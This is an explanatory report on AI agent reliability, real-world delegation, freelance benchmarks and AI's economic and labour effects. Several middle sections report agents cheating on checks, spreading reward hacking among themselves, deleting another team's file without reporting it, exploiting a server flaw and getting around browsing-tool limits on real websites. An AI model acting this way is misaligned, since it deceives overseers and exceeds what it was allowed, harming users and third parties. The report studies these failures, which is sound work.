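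Consistency means that an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. To score the consistency of outcomes, the researchers compute (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate over repeated runs, and average the results. An agent that always completes the same half of its tasks and never completes the rest scores 1, while an agent with even odds on every task scores 0, although both succeed half the time. The first agent is much easier to work with because its user can learn which tasks to give it. Other metrics compare the agent's actions, and the time and money it spends, from run to run.

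An agent's robustness is the share of its normal success rate that it keeps when conditions change. To test this, the researchers make a tool time out, reorder the fields in a data file, or reword a request from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". An agent whose success rate drops from 60% to 48% scores 0.8.

Predictability is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The main measure is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that succeeds on 60% of its tasks scores 0.67 if it always reports 90% confidence and 0.76 if it always reports 60%. It scores 1 only if it reports 100% confidence before every task it will complete and 0% before every task it will fail, in which case it could pass the 0% tasks to a person.

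Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly, as how often an agent breaks rules, such as one against exposing personal data, and how much harm it does when it breaks them. They leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaved well 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average. The US aviation regulator, by comparison, aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

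The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose but overall reliability barely improved, and the leading companies' models all had similar scores. The study predates this autumn's models, so it can't show whether reliability has improved more in those. A third of its consistency score depends on whether an agent takes the same route each time, which matters to an auditor but hardly to someone who only wants working code.

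### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent has to take 100 steps to finish a job, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a single error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the agent succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a job of 1,000 steps, the chance is about one in 23,000.

Checking the work makes long jobs much more likely to succeed. If a reviewer catches and corrects nine errors in ten, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and a 100-step job has about a 90% chance of success (0.999¹⁰⁰). With the same reviewer, a 1,000-step job is about as likely to succeed as an unreviewed 100-step job.

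On this model, an agent must halve its rate of uncorrected errors to take on jobs twice as long. The best 50% time horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, a factor of 32, so uncorrected errors per hour of work would have had to fall by about 97%. This can be consistent with the small gains that Rabanser and colleagues found, because the two results measure different things. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes can finish much longer jobs but may still misjudge its chances of success or fail when someone renames a database field.

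The assumption of independence is wrong in several ways, some of which make the 37% too pessimistic. Errors tend to cluster in particular tasks. If an agent makes no errors on half its jobs and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it completes 57% of its jobs. METR's data contain some evidence of clustering, since repeated attempts at a task usually all succeeded or all failed. The shape of the success curve also suggests clustering. If every minute of work carried the same risk, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured about a fifth, as one would expect if some tasks are much riskier per minute than others.

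Clustering makes a second reviewer less useful, however. Two reviewers who each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated. But if the second reviewer is a copy of the first, with the same blind spots, it may catch almost nothing the first missed. A company that has one copy of a model check another's work should therefore not multiply the two error rates.

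Agents that work in groups can also pass on bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could cheat on a task by satisfying an automatic check without doing the work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating spread even when it was caught, with 34% of agents cheating after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat they had seen. Agents were also more likely to cheat on a new task if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat (70%) than if they had seen an empty record (32%). When a thousand agents work on one job, their errors may therefore cluster, and calculations that treat each agent separately will not predict this.

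### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

The most detailed public figures on real work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which was published on 18 November and covers tasks that the company's researchers hand to agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

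These averages cover very different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in TechRadar that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. An overall rate can therefore rise because people delegate more of the easy work. For example, if these were the only two kinds of task and checks on training runs grew from 10% to 40% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% even if agents got no better at either.

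OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the doubling. People also tend to give harder jobs to an assistant they have come to trust, which could make the measured improvement smaller than the real one. Benchmark results improved quickly over the same period, so better models probably explain much of the doubling, but the data don't show how much.

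Success rates depend heavily on whether the system works unassisted. For an earlier set of figures, from September, The Rundown AI reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had required human intervention, and that OpenAI's charts left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can handle well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. A system could meet that goal and still have an unassisted success rate below 50% on much shorter tasks, because the goal allows human help.

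An agent that fails half the time can still save time overall. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and the researcher does it personally whenever the agent fails. At a 46% success rate, delegating saves time on average if instructing the agent and checking its work together take less than 1 hour 23 minutes (46% of three hours). At March's rate of 23%, the limit was about 41 minutes. Reliability therefore matters less to experts, who can often recognise a bad result at a glance, than to people who would have to redo the work to check it.

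OpenAI's researchers evidently think agents are worth using despite their flaws. The Rundown AI reports that the median researcher's use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The same researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop", meaning plausible but poor output.

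### Naam's argument about real work

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues from these data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do at work. Besides OpenAI's report, Naam uses figures that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. From benchmark trends, Naam projects a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario, so the gap has been widening.

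Naam blames the tidiness of benchmark tasks, and disputes forecasts that extend the benchmark trend to tasks that take months or years and conclude that superintelligence is close. Naam doesn't deny that current systems are impressive.

OpenAI's published success rates give a rough check on the 12-minute figure. If tasks in the two groups typically take three and six hours, fitting METR's formula to October's success rates of 46% and 35% gives a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours and an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes. So the internal horizon does seem very short at 80%, although this result is extrapolated from much longer tasks. The gap is far smaller at 50%, where the horizon of 27 hours on METR's tasks is about 12 times as long as the internal 2.3 hours.

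One of the three objections Naam records is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, from which the benchmark horizons were projected, may not be the ideal measure. This objection has some merit. METR's own measurement in November implies an 80% horizon of only five or six hours, which is about 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, rather than 133 times. Naam finds a similar gap, 33-fold, when comparing the same models on both sides, so 27 is the better figure to quote.

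Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. A lead large enough to close a 30-fold gap would be surprising, since the companies' public models score so similarly on most tests. But outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic has not published comparable data, and Naam criticises the company for redacting the most compelling evidence from METR's assessment of its research.

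The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious. METR's tasks all have solutions, but researchers at work may ask for things nobody could do, such as making a bad idea succeed. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. With the curve from the earlier example of a 27-hour horizon, this alone would make the agent's 80% horizon five times shorter. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. Impossible tasks might therefore explain a good part of the gap. They would matter much less at 50%, where the gap is indeed smaller.

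Even after these corrections, a gap of roughly tenfold remains at 50%. For anyone planning to hand over work, the internal figures are a better guide than the benchmark. They are less useful for judging the pace of progress, because a gap of fixed size would delay the trend without slowing it, and seven months of data from a changing mix of tasks can't reliably show whether the gap is growing.

### Paid freelance and professional work

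The Remote Labor Index tests agents on complete freelance projects, such as an architectural drawing, an animation or a web application. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test has 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work. The projects average about 25 hours and $600 each.

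When the benchmark appeared in 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports later scores of 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3% for Opus 4.8, 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The latest model, Fable 5.2, scores 41.3%. In not much more than a year, the best agent has gone from satisfying one client in forty to satisfying two in five. A second freelancer would not always match the first freelancer's work either, so a model could equal human professionals while scoring well below 100%.

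This result complicates Naam's argument. An agent that satisfies the client on 41% of projects averaging 25 hours does far better, relative to the length of the work, than agents do on OpenAI's internal tasks. A likely reason is that a freelance brief contains everything the worker needs, while a researcher's request may depend on months of shared history. If so, missing context limits current agents more than job length does.

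In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the Remote Labor Index and on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that even a very high score would not mean that AI could do a whole digital job, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. An accountant, for instance, also has to find out which report the client needs and why last year's figures are missing.

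Evidence from office tasks suggests that improvement is broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gathered over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks from an official US list of occupations. Models improved gradually across most of the tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. The jumps on the Remote Labor Index don't necessarily contradict this, because that benchmark only counts projects that are good enough to accept. Steady improvement adds nothing to the score while the work is unacceptable, then raises it sharply when many projects become acceptable together.

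### Cheating in tests

Agents sometimes fail at jobs they could have done properly. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

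| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weights models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, small differences mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it might cheat no more often than its nearest rivals from OpenAI. The large differences are real, and they show that a high rate of cheating is avoidable. The rate can also change quickly within one company, as Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for the public tests under a conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

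Even a 0.8% rate of cheating matters when agents do many tasks. If everyday work resembled the scenarios and the runs were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks, and Fable 5.2 would reach a 50% chance after about 17. Real work may well offer fewer opportunities to cheat than a test of cheating does, but a supervisor has no automatic way of knowing which task to distrust.

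Doing well on this test doesn't make a model dependable in other respects. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks, including one on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read. Google's newest models were among the strongest on that benchmark, according to Faisal. A firm that worries mainly about hostile web pages might therefore choose a different model than a firm that worries about false reports of success.

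Cheating is a borderline case between unreliability and misalignment. The agent can do what the user wants, but its training rewarded it for passing checks, and sometimes it passes them without doing what the user wanted. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to behave badly in more serious ways. If that holds generally, the cheating rate is a useful warning even when the individual cheats are trivial.

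### Unintended actions on real websites

Agents have also done things outside tests that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted wrongly on real websites, some run by federal, state or local governments in the United States. Claude used a flaw in a server's software to run commands on it, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own browsing tool. In most cases, it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

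Anthropic does not name the organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It briefed the White House on the government cases and notified each agency involved.

Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal impact, and considers them much less severe than the incidents it reported in July and September, in which agents broke into other organisations' systems. It has still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. When agents take actions like these, checking their work also helps less, because a reviewer who reads only the finished work cannot stop a form that the agent has already sent.

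Reports from ordinary users suggest that most such failures are minor. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, unverified and sorted by an AI classifier. About 79% describe no real damage or a loss that the user could recover from, 17.1% describe a significant loss, and 3.4%, or 121 reports, describe irreversible or critical harm. The most common complaint, in 43% of reports, is overeagerness, where the agent does more than the user asked, and 17% involve destructive actions. These percentages cover only the failures that users chose to report. They can't be turned into a failure rate because nobody has counted the sessions that went well.

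## Economic growth: from technical capability to output

An AI agent that can complete two in five freelance projects to the client's satisfaction adds to a country's output only when people use it, and only to the extent that it saves work or improves the result. Economists have a simple method for estimating economy-wide growth from such savings, and many forecasts of AI's effect start from it.

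### Share of tasks times cost saving

Suppose a company spends $100 on making its product, $5 of which goes on answering customers' emails, and an AI system makes the emails 20% cheaper. The company saves $1, so the product costs 1% less to make, and the same workers and machines can turn out about 1% more. The calculation for a country is the same:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

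*The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu that circulated in 2024 and appeared in a journal in 2025, applies a productivity formula to AI. The formula weights each task by its share of GDP. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

Acemoglu used earlier estimates that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. In experiments, AI had cut the labour cost of a task by 27% on average. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving on each task was 14.4%. The forecast gain over ten years was therefore 4.6% × 14.4%, or about 0.66%.

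The gain Acemoglu expected from AI over ten years is very small, equal to five months of ordinary productivity growth at the recent US rate. ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, puts growth in US output per hour at 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% a year since (ITIF, 2025).

The forecast is now mainly of historical interest, because its inputs describe the chatbots of 2023. In the experiments behind the 27%, people used AI to help them write or answer customers' questions, and none involved an agent working alone for hours. The formula is still in use. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates the same two inputs but counts a wider range of occupations as affected.

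### What a much larger gain would require

A larger forecast requires larger inputs and a small correction to the formula. If everything cost half as much to make, the same resources would produce twice as much, a gain of 100%, not 50%. In general, a total cost saving of x multiplies output by 1/(1 − x). The first row below is Acemoglu's forecast, and the others are illustrations.

| Share of tasks | Saving on each | Total saving | Extra output | Extra growth per year over ten years |
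|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.67% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 33% | 2.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 178% | 10.8% |

In the second row, firms automate everything that Acemoglu thought AI could affect, but the technology doesn't improve. Annual growth rises by 0.3 percentage points, which statisticians would struggle to detect. In the fourth row, US productivity would grow nearly three times as fast as it has recently, which most people would notice.

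How much time AI saves on each task depends on its reliability as well as its capability. In the earlier example, a researcher delegates a three-hour task to an agent with a 46% success rate. If instructing the agent and checking its work took 45 minutes, the researcher would save an average of 38 minutes, or 21%. Saving half the time would require a 75% success rate with the same supervision, or a smaller improvement in the success rate combined with less supervision.

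No single growth rate marks an industrial revolution. During the first one, British income per head probably grew by less than 1% a year, which is slow by today's standards. That growth was remarkable because it followed millennia of almost none and then continued. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) cites growth of roughly 2% a year in US income per head over the past 150 years, enough to multiply income about twentyfold. To match that increase through cheaper tasks alone, AI would have to cut the cost of everything by 95%. Income per head would grow by about 6% a year if the change took 50 years, and by about 35% a year if it took ten.

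Another possible test is a similar jump in the growth rate. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy defined explosive growth as world output growing by 30% a year, about ten times its recent rate. No row in the table reaches this, and even the last describes a single burst that ends when firms have finished automating. The fourth row would be transformative on the productivity indicator, but it leaves people a third richer, far short of the strict definition.

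The formula also leaves out anything AI makes possible for the first time, such as a new drug or a faster rate of invention, because these are not cost savings on existing tasks. Acemoglu set such discoveries aside as unlikely to matter within ten years. That judgement looks less safe after this autumn's mathematical results, though a proof about prime numbers does not itself raise economic output.

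### Programmers with and without AI

AI slowed experienced developers down in the best-known attempt to measure its cost saving in programming, where the saving should be largest because models are so strong at it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, 246 in all, and a simulated coin toss decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

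The jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed, even though the developers could ignore it whenever they expected it not to help. The jobs averaged two hours, so the delay was over 20 minutes. The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

The trial is good evidence about its own setting, but Becker and colleagues say it doesn't show that AI is useless elsewhere. The developers knew their code very well, and METR has separately found that maintainers can be many times faster than newcomers on the same repairs, so the AI had less time to save. The models, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, had time horizons of under an hour. The finding about self-assessment has stayed more relevant, because most other evidence on AI's benefits comes from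 asking people how much time they think they saved.

A larger trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, began in August 2025. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers returning from the first trial (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (−15% to +9%), so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

The true saving was probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants withheld jobs from the trial for the same reason. One said they avoided jobs that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. The trial therefore missed the developers and jobs with the most to gain, and METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound and only very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up. METR had also cut the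 developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

Measuring what AI contributes is getting harder because fewer programmers are willing to work without it. METR's latest experiment, a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares two models instead. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain from one model to another within a year, but a computer can measure the result of this task immediately, and models perform best on tasks of that kind.

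Faster programming does not always lead to more software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) tracked 718 firms using 300 million records of coding, meetings and other work, and compared firms that adopted AI at different times. Both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but output rose by less. With agents, the obstacle was code review, in which a colleague checks each change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent more changes back for revision. In the formula, the higher cost of review offsets part of the savings on coding.

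Programmers' own reports of how much time AI saves them are hard to interpret. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by the software company Atlassian, in which the share of developers who said they saved ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. Models improved a great deal that year, so the real savings probably didn't collapse. Developers may have become more realistic, or started to count the time they spend correcting AI's output.

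### Scientists and their growing backlog

If AI sped up science, it could raise growth for as long as the improvement lasted. Baily and colleagues compare AI in this role to the microscope. Codreanu and colleagues, whose institutions include Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, looked for early signs of such a speed-up in a survey of 637 US and UK scientists. They also examined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models.

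Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day, and on average they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research. Saving seven hours in a 45-hour week would allow 18% more research if the extra hours were as productive as the rest. If all growth in income per head came from research, and research everywhere sped up by 18%, growth of 2% a year would become about 2.4%. That would be worth trillions of dollars over the decades but far less than a new industrial revolution.

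Even this is probably too generous, because research has slow stages that AI has barely touched. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that nearly half of the scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A biologist who has ten good ideas a week but equipment to test only one gains little from having twenty. The scientists also told Codreanu and colleagues that they spent substantial time checking AI output, and there was some shift towards safer questions. Hall similarly writes in Scientific American, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that AI helps less at the laboratory bench.

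Company researchers have a stake in such findings, and the METR trial is a reason to distrust the seven-hour figure. The backlog is more convincing because it is unflattering to Google, which published it. Data from OpenAI also fit it. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Of those surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though they had all enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

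### Building data centres is not the same as using AI

AI already has a visible effect on the American economy, but most of it comes from spending on data centres and the accompanying stock market boom. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not its computers are later put to good use. The effect of using AI appears separately, as higher productivity, and may come years later.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated how much data-centre spending has raised US GDP. The United States now spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment in them. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman put the extra spending into the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and found that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

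Imports explain nearly all of the difference. When an American company buys $1 million of chips from Taiwan, the purchase adds $1 million to investment and $1 million to imports, which are subtracted from GDP, so the two cancel out. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes abroad. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP in spending on things made in America, such as the buildings. The rest of the spending raises output in the countries that make the equipment.

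The rise in AI companies' share prices has had about as large an effect, since people with more wealth spend more. Together the buildout and the stock market have raised US GDP by about 0.6%. The similarity to Acemoglu's 0.66% is a coincidence, because Acemoglu was forecasting productivity and Furman measured demand. If the buildout stopped and the share gains vanished, Furman's model implies that the lost demand would lower growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second.

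Investment in data centres and computing equipment has displaced some other investment. With the economy already near full employment, the extra demand pushes up interest rates, which discourages building elsewhere. Other private investment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

The boom could get much larger. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects $10.3 trillion of investment in US data centres between 2025 and 2032, averaging 3.6% of GDP a year. That would be a larger share of the economy than was spent on building the canals, the railways or the electricity network. Spending on this scale would show how much investors expect from AI, but investors have sometimes been wrong about how soon returns would come.

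Furman believes that the use of AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but he calls the signs of this "debatable and not large". Economists at the Federal Reserve are a little more sceptical. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the effect on national productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They still expect large and lasting effects eventually.

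Managers give a similar account of their own firms. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, twice what Acemoglu forecast for ten. The survey dates from early 2026, before this year's best agents, so its forecasts are less useful than its figures for the past.

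In February, Fortune's *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported a more optimistic view, that US productivity growth had doubled in 2025 as firms entered the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. In a J-curve, measured productivity falls before it rises, because firms adopting a new technology first spend time and money on reorganising, and statistics don't count most of that effort as output. The pickup began before firms were using generative AI, so it is poor evidence that the harvest phase has started, though the J-curve may well describe what is coming. A J-curve is also hard to refute, since it predicts disappointing productivity at first even when a technology succeeds.

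### The case for slow change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for gradual change. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the view of AI as akin to a separate species, and expect it to spread as other technologies have, at a speed that people and organisations largely determine.

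They have since restated this position with a colleague in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than capabilities will. They also criticise people who defend existing institutions as they are, and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example of harmful caution.

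Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to show how a bottleneck works. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. If a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test, AI that made discovery instantaneous would cut the total from twelve years to eight. Doubling the speed of the trials would save just as much. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask which parts of the testing could safely be faster, for example by simulating some of it on a computer.

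The history of electrification supports the point about reorganisation. Rinehart (2026) told the Senate's banking committee that the redesign of US factories around electric power gathered pace only after 1914–17. The first central power stations had opened more than thirty years earlier. The code reviewers in Chen and Stratton's firms and the scientists' backlogs are present-day examples of the same pattern, in which one stage of the work has changed and the others have not.

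The analogy with electricity is weaker in other respects. A factory owner had to buy motors and often a new building, whereas a firm can try an AI agent in an afternoon. Most firms in the executives' survey were using AI within about three years of ChatGPT's release. Their use was shallow, with executives averaging 1.5 hours a week. But capable agents may require less adaptation from users than earlier software did, because they can read existing documents and learn existing tools. AI may also learn to do the tasks that are now bottlenecks. If agents could be trusted to review code, the obstacle that Chen and Stratton found would largely go away.

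### The case for explosive growth

The opposing argument concerns AI systems that can do nearly all work, including physical work with robots. Such systems don't exist yet. The argument's supporters accept that people are the bottleneck and conclude that such systems would remove that bottleneck by replacing people.

In an ordinary economy, investment runs into diminishing returns. A second computer on the same desk adds little, because there is still only one person to use it. If machines could do the person's job as well, each new machine would in effect bring its own worker. Output would then grow in proportion to the stock of machines, and part of that output could go into making more machines. The growth rate would be:

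growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation

A rich country's capital is worth very roughly three times its annual output, so a dollar of capital goes with about 33 cents of output a year. If the country reinvests 25% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year, the formula gives annual growth of 0.25 × 0.33 − 0.05, or about 3.3%. Replacing all labour would therefore not by itself make growth explosive. For growth to reach 30%, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.40 a year, about four times as much as now, or people would have to reinvest far more of their output.

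Supporters reply that AI workers might cost far less than the people they replaced, so a modest amount of equipment could produce a lot. They add that AI could also do research, which would keep raising the output of each machine. Davidson's argument relied heavily on this feedback between output and ideas. Whether AI research can sustain such feedback is a separate question with its own evidence, but without some improvement of this kind, the predicted growth would not follow.

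The argument also holds only if "nearly all" means almost everything. Suppose that people must still do 20% of the work, measured by cost, and that this work has no substitute. Even if the other 80% became free and everyone moved into the remaining jobs, output could rise at most fivefold (1/0.2). If people had to do only 1% of the work, the limit would be a hundredfold. A fivefold rise within a generation would be extraordinary, but growth would slow as the economy approached the limit. Output could exceed these limits if customers accepted substitutes for the work that people still do, as most listeners accept a recording in place of a live band.

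Today's systems are far from meeting this condition. Even the best agent does worse than a paid professional on most computer-based freelance projects, and success on those projects would not show that agents could do nursing or plumbing. The condition could still be met eventually, since agents have improved steeply on those projects within about a year.

Some bottlenecks would remain even with perfect workers. A trial that looks for side effects after five years takes five years, and voters can keep a ban on AI doctors however good the doctors are. Kapoor and colleagues are right that people who forecast a century's progress in a few years often overlook such limits. But the larger the gain from removing a restriction, the greater the pressure to remove it, especially if a rival country has already done so. A legal barrier that delays a 2% gain for decades might be removed much sooner if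 the gain were 200%.

The physical requirement is the hardest to get around. At 30% growth a year, the whole economy, including its mines, power stations and chip factories, doubles in under three years. Machines would be making other machines so quickly that equipment would become steadily cheaper. At present, however, demand for computing equipment is growing faster than industry can supply it. The New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics (2026) reports that spending on AI has pushed prices up over the past two years. Carollo and colleagues find the same for memory chips and other inputs to data centres, with effects large enough to raise overall inflation.

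## Labour: which jobs and wages have changed so far

The newest official figures show no sign that AI has put large numbers of Americans out of work. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026). But the same release showed that the economy lost 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and that hourly pay rose by 3% while prices rose by 3.7%. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) adds that the labour force shrank by 1 million over the year. The unemployment rate can fall when unemployed people retire or give up looking for work, because they no longer count as unemployed.

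An effect on one group of workers could easily go unnoticed in these totals, so economists compare workers whose jobs AI could affect a lot with workers whose jobs it could hardly affect.

### Exposure, displacement and augmentation

An occupation's exposure is the extent to which AI could do its tasks or speed them up. To measure it, researchers usually take the occupation's tasks from an official US list, rate how exposed each one is and combine the ratings. Other measures count how often people use AI for those tasks. High exposure doesn't mean a job is in danger. The American think tank EIG (2025) found that highly exposed workers were better paid and less likely to be unemployed than other workers.

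Displacement happens when AI takes over tasks that employers used to pay people to do. Augmentation happens when AI makes people more productive at tasks they still do. AI can also create new tasks, such as checking its output.

Displacing people from some of an occupation's tasks can raise or lower employment in the occupation as a whole. Suppose a country has 1,000 programmers, and agents take over 40% of the work on every program. If customers want the same amount of software as before, 600 programmers are enough. But software is now cheaper to make. If programmers' pay is the only cost and firms pass on the whole saving, the price falls by 40% and customers buy more. Employment gets back to 1,000 if they buy 67% more software (1/0.6), and reaches 1,200 if they buy twice as much. In general:

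new employment = 1,000 × 0.6^(1 − e)

Here e is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Employment falls to about 775 if e is 0.5 and rises to about 1,290 if e is 1.5. It falls whenever e is below 1 and rises whenever e is above 1, so we can't predict even the direction of the change from a measure of exposure unless we also know how much more people would buy if the price fell.

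The total can also hide a change in who has the jobs. If agents mainly take over the routine coding that firms used to give to beginners, firms may hire fewer juniors and more programmers with experience. IntuitionLabs (2026) cites figures from IEEE Spectrum in which US employment of "programmers" fell by 27.5% between 2023 and 2025, while employment of "software developers", who do more design, fell by only 0.3%. This difference fits with AI taking over routine coding, although some firms may have just changed people's job titles.

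### Young workers in exposed occupations

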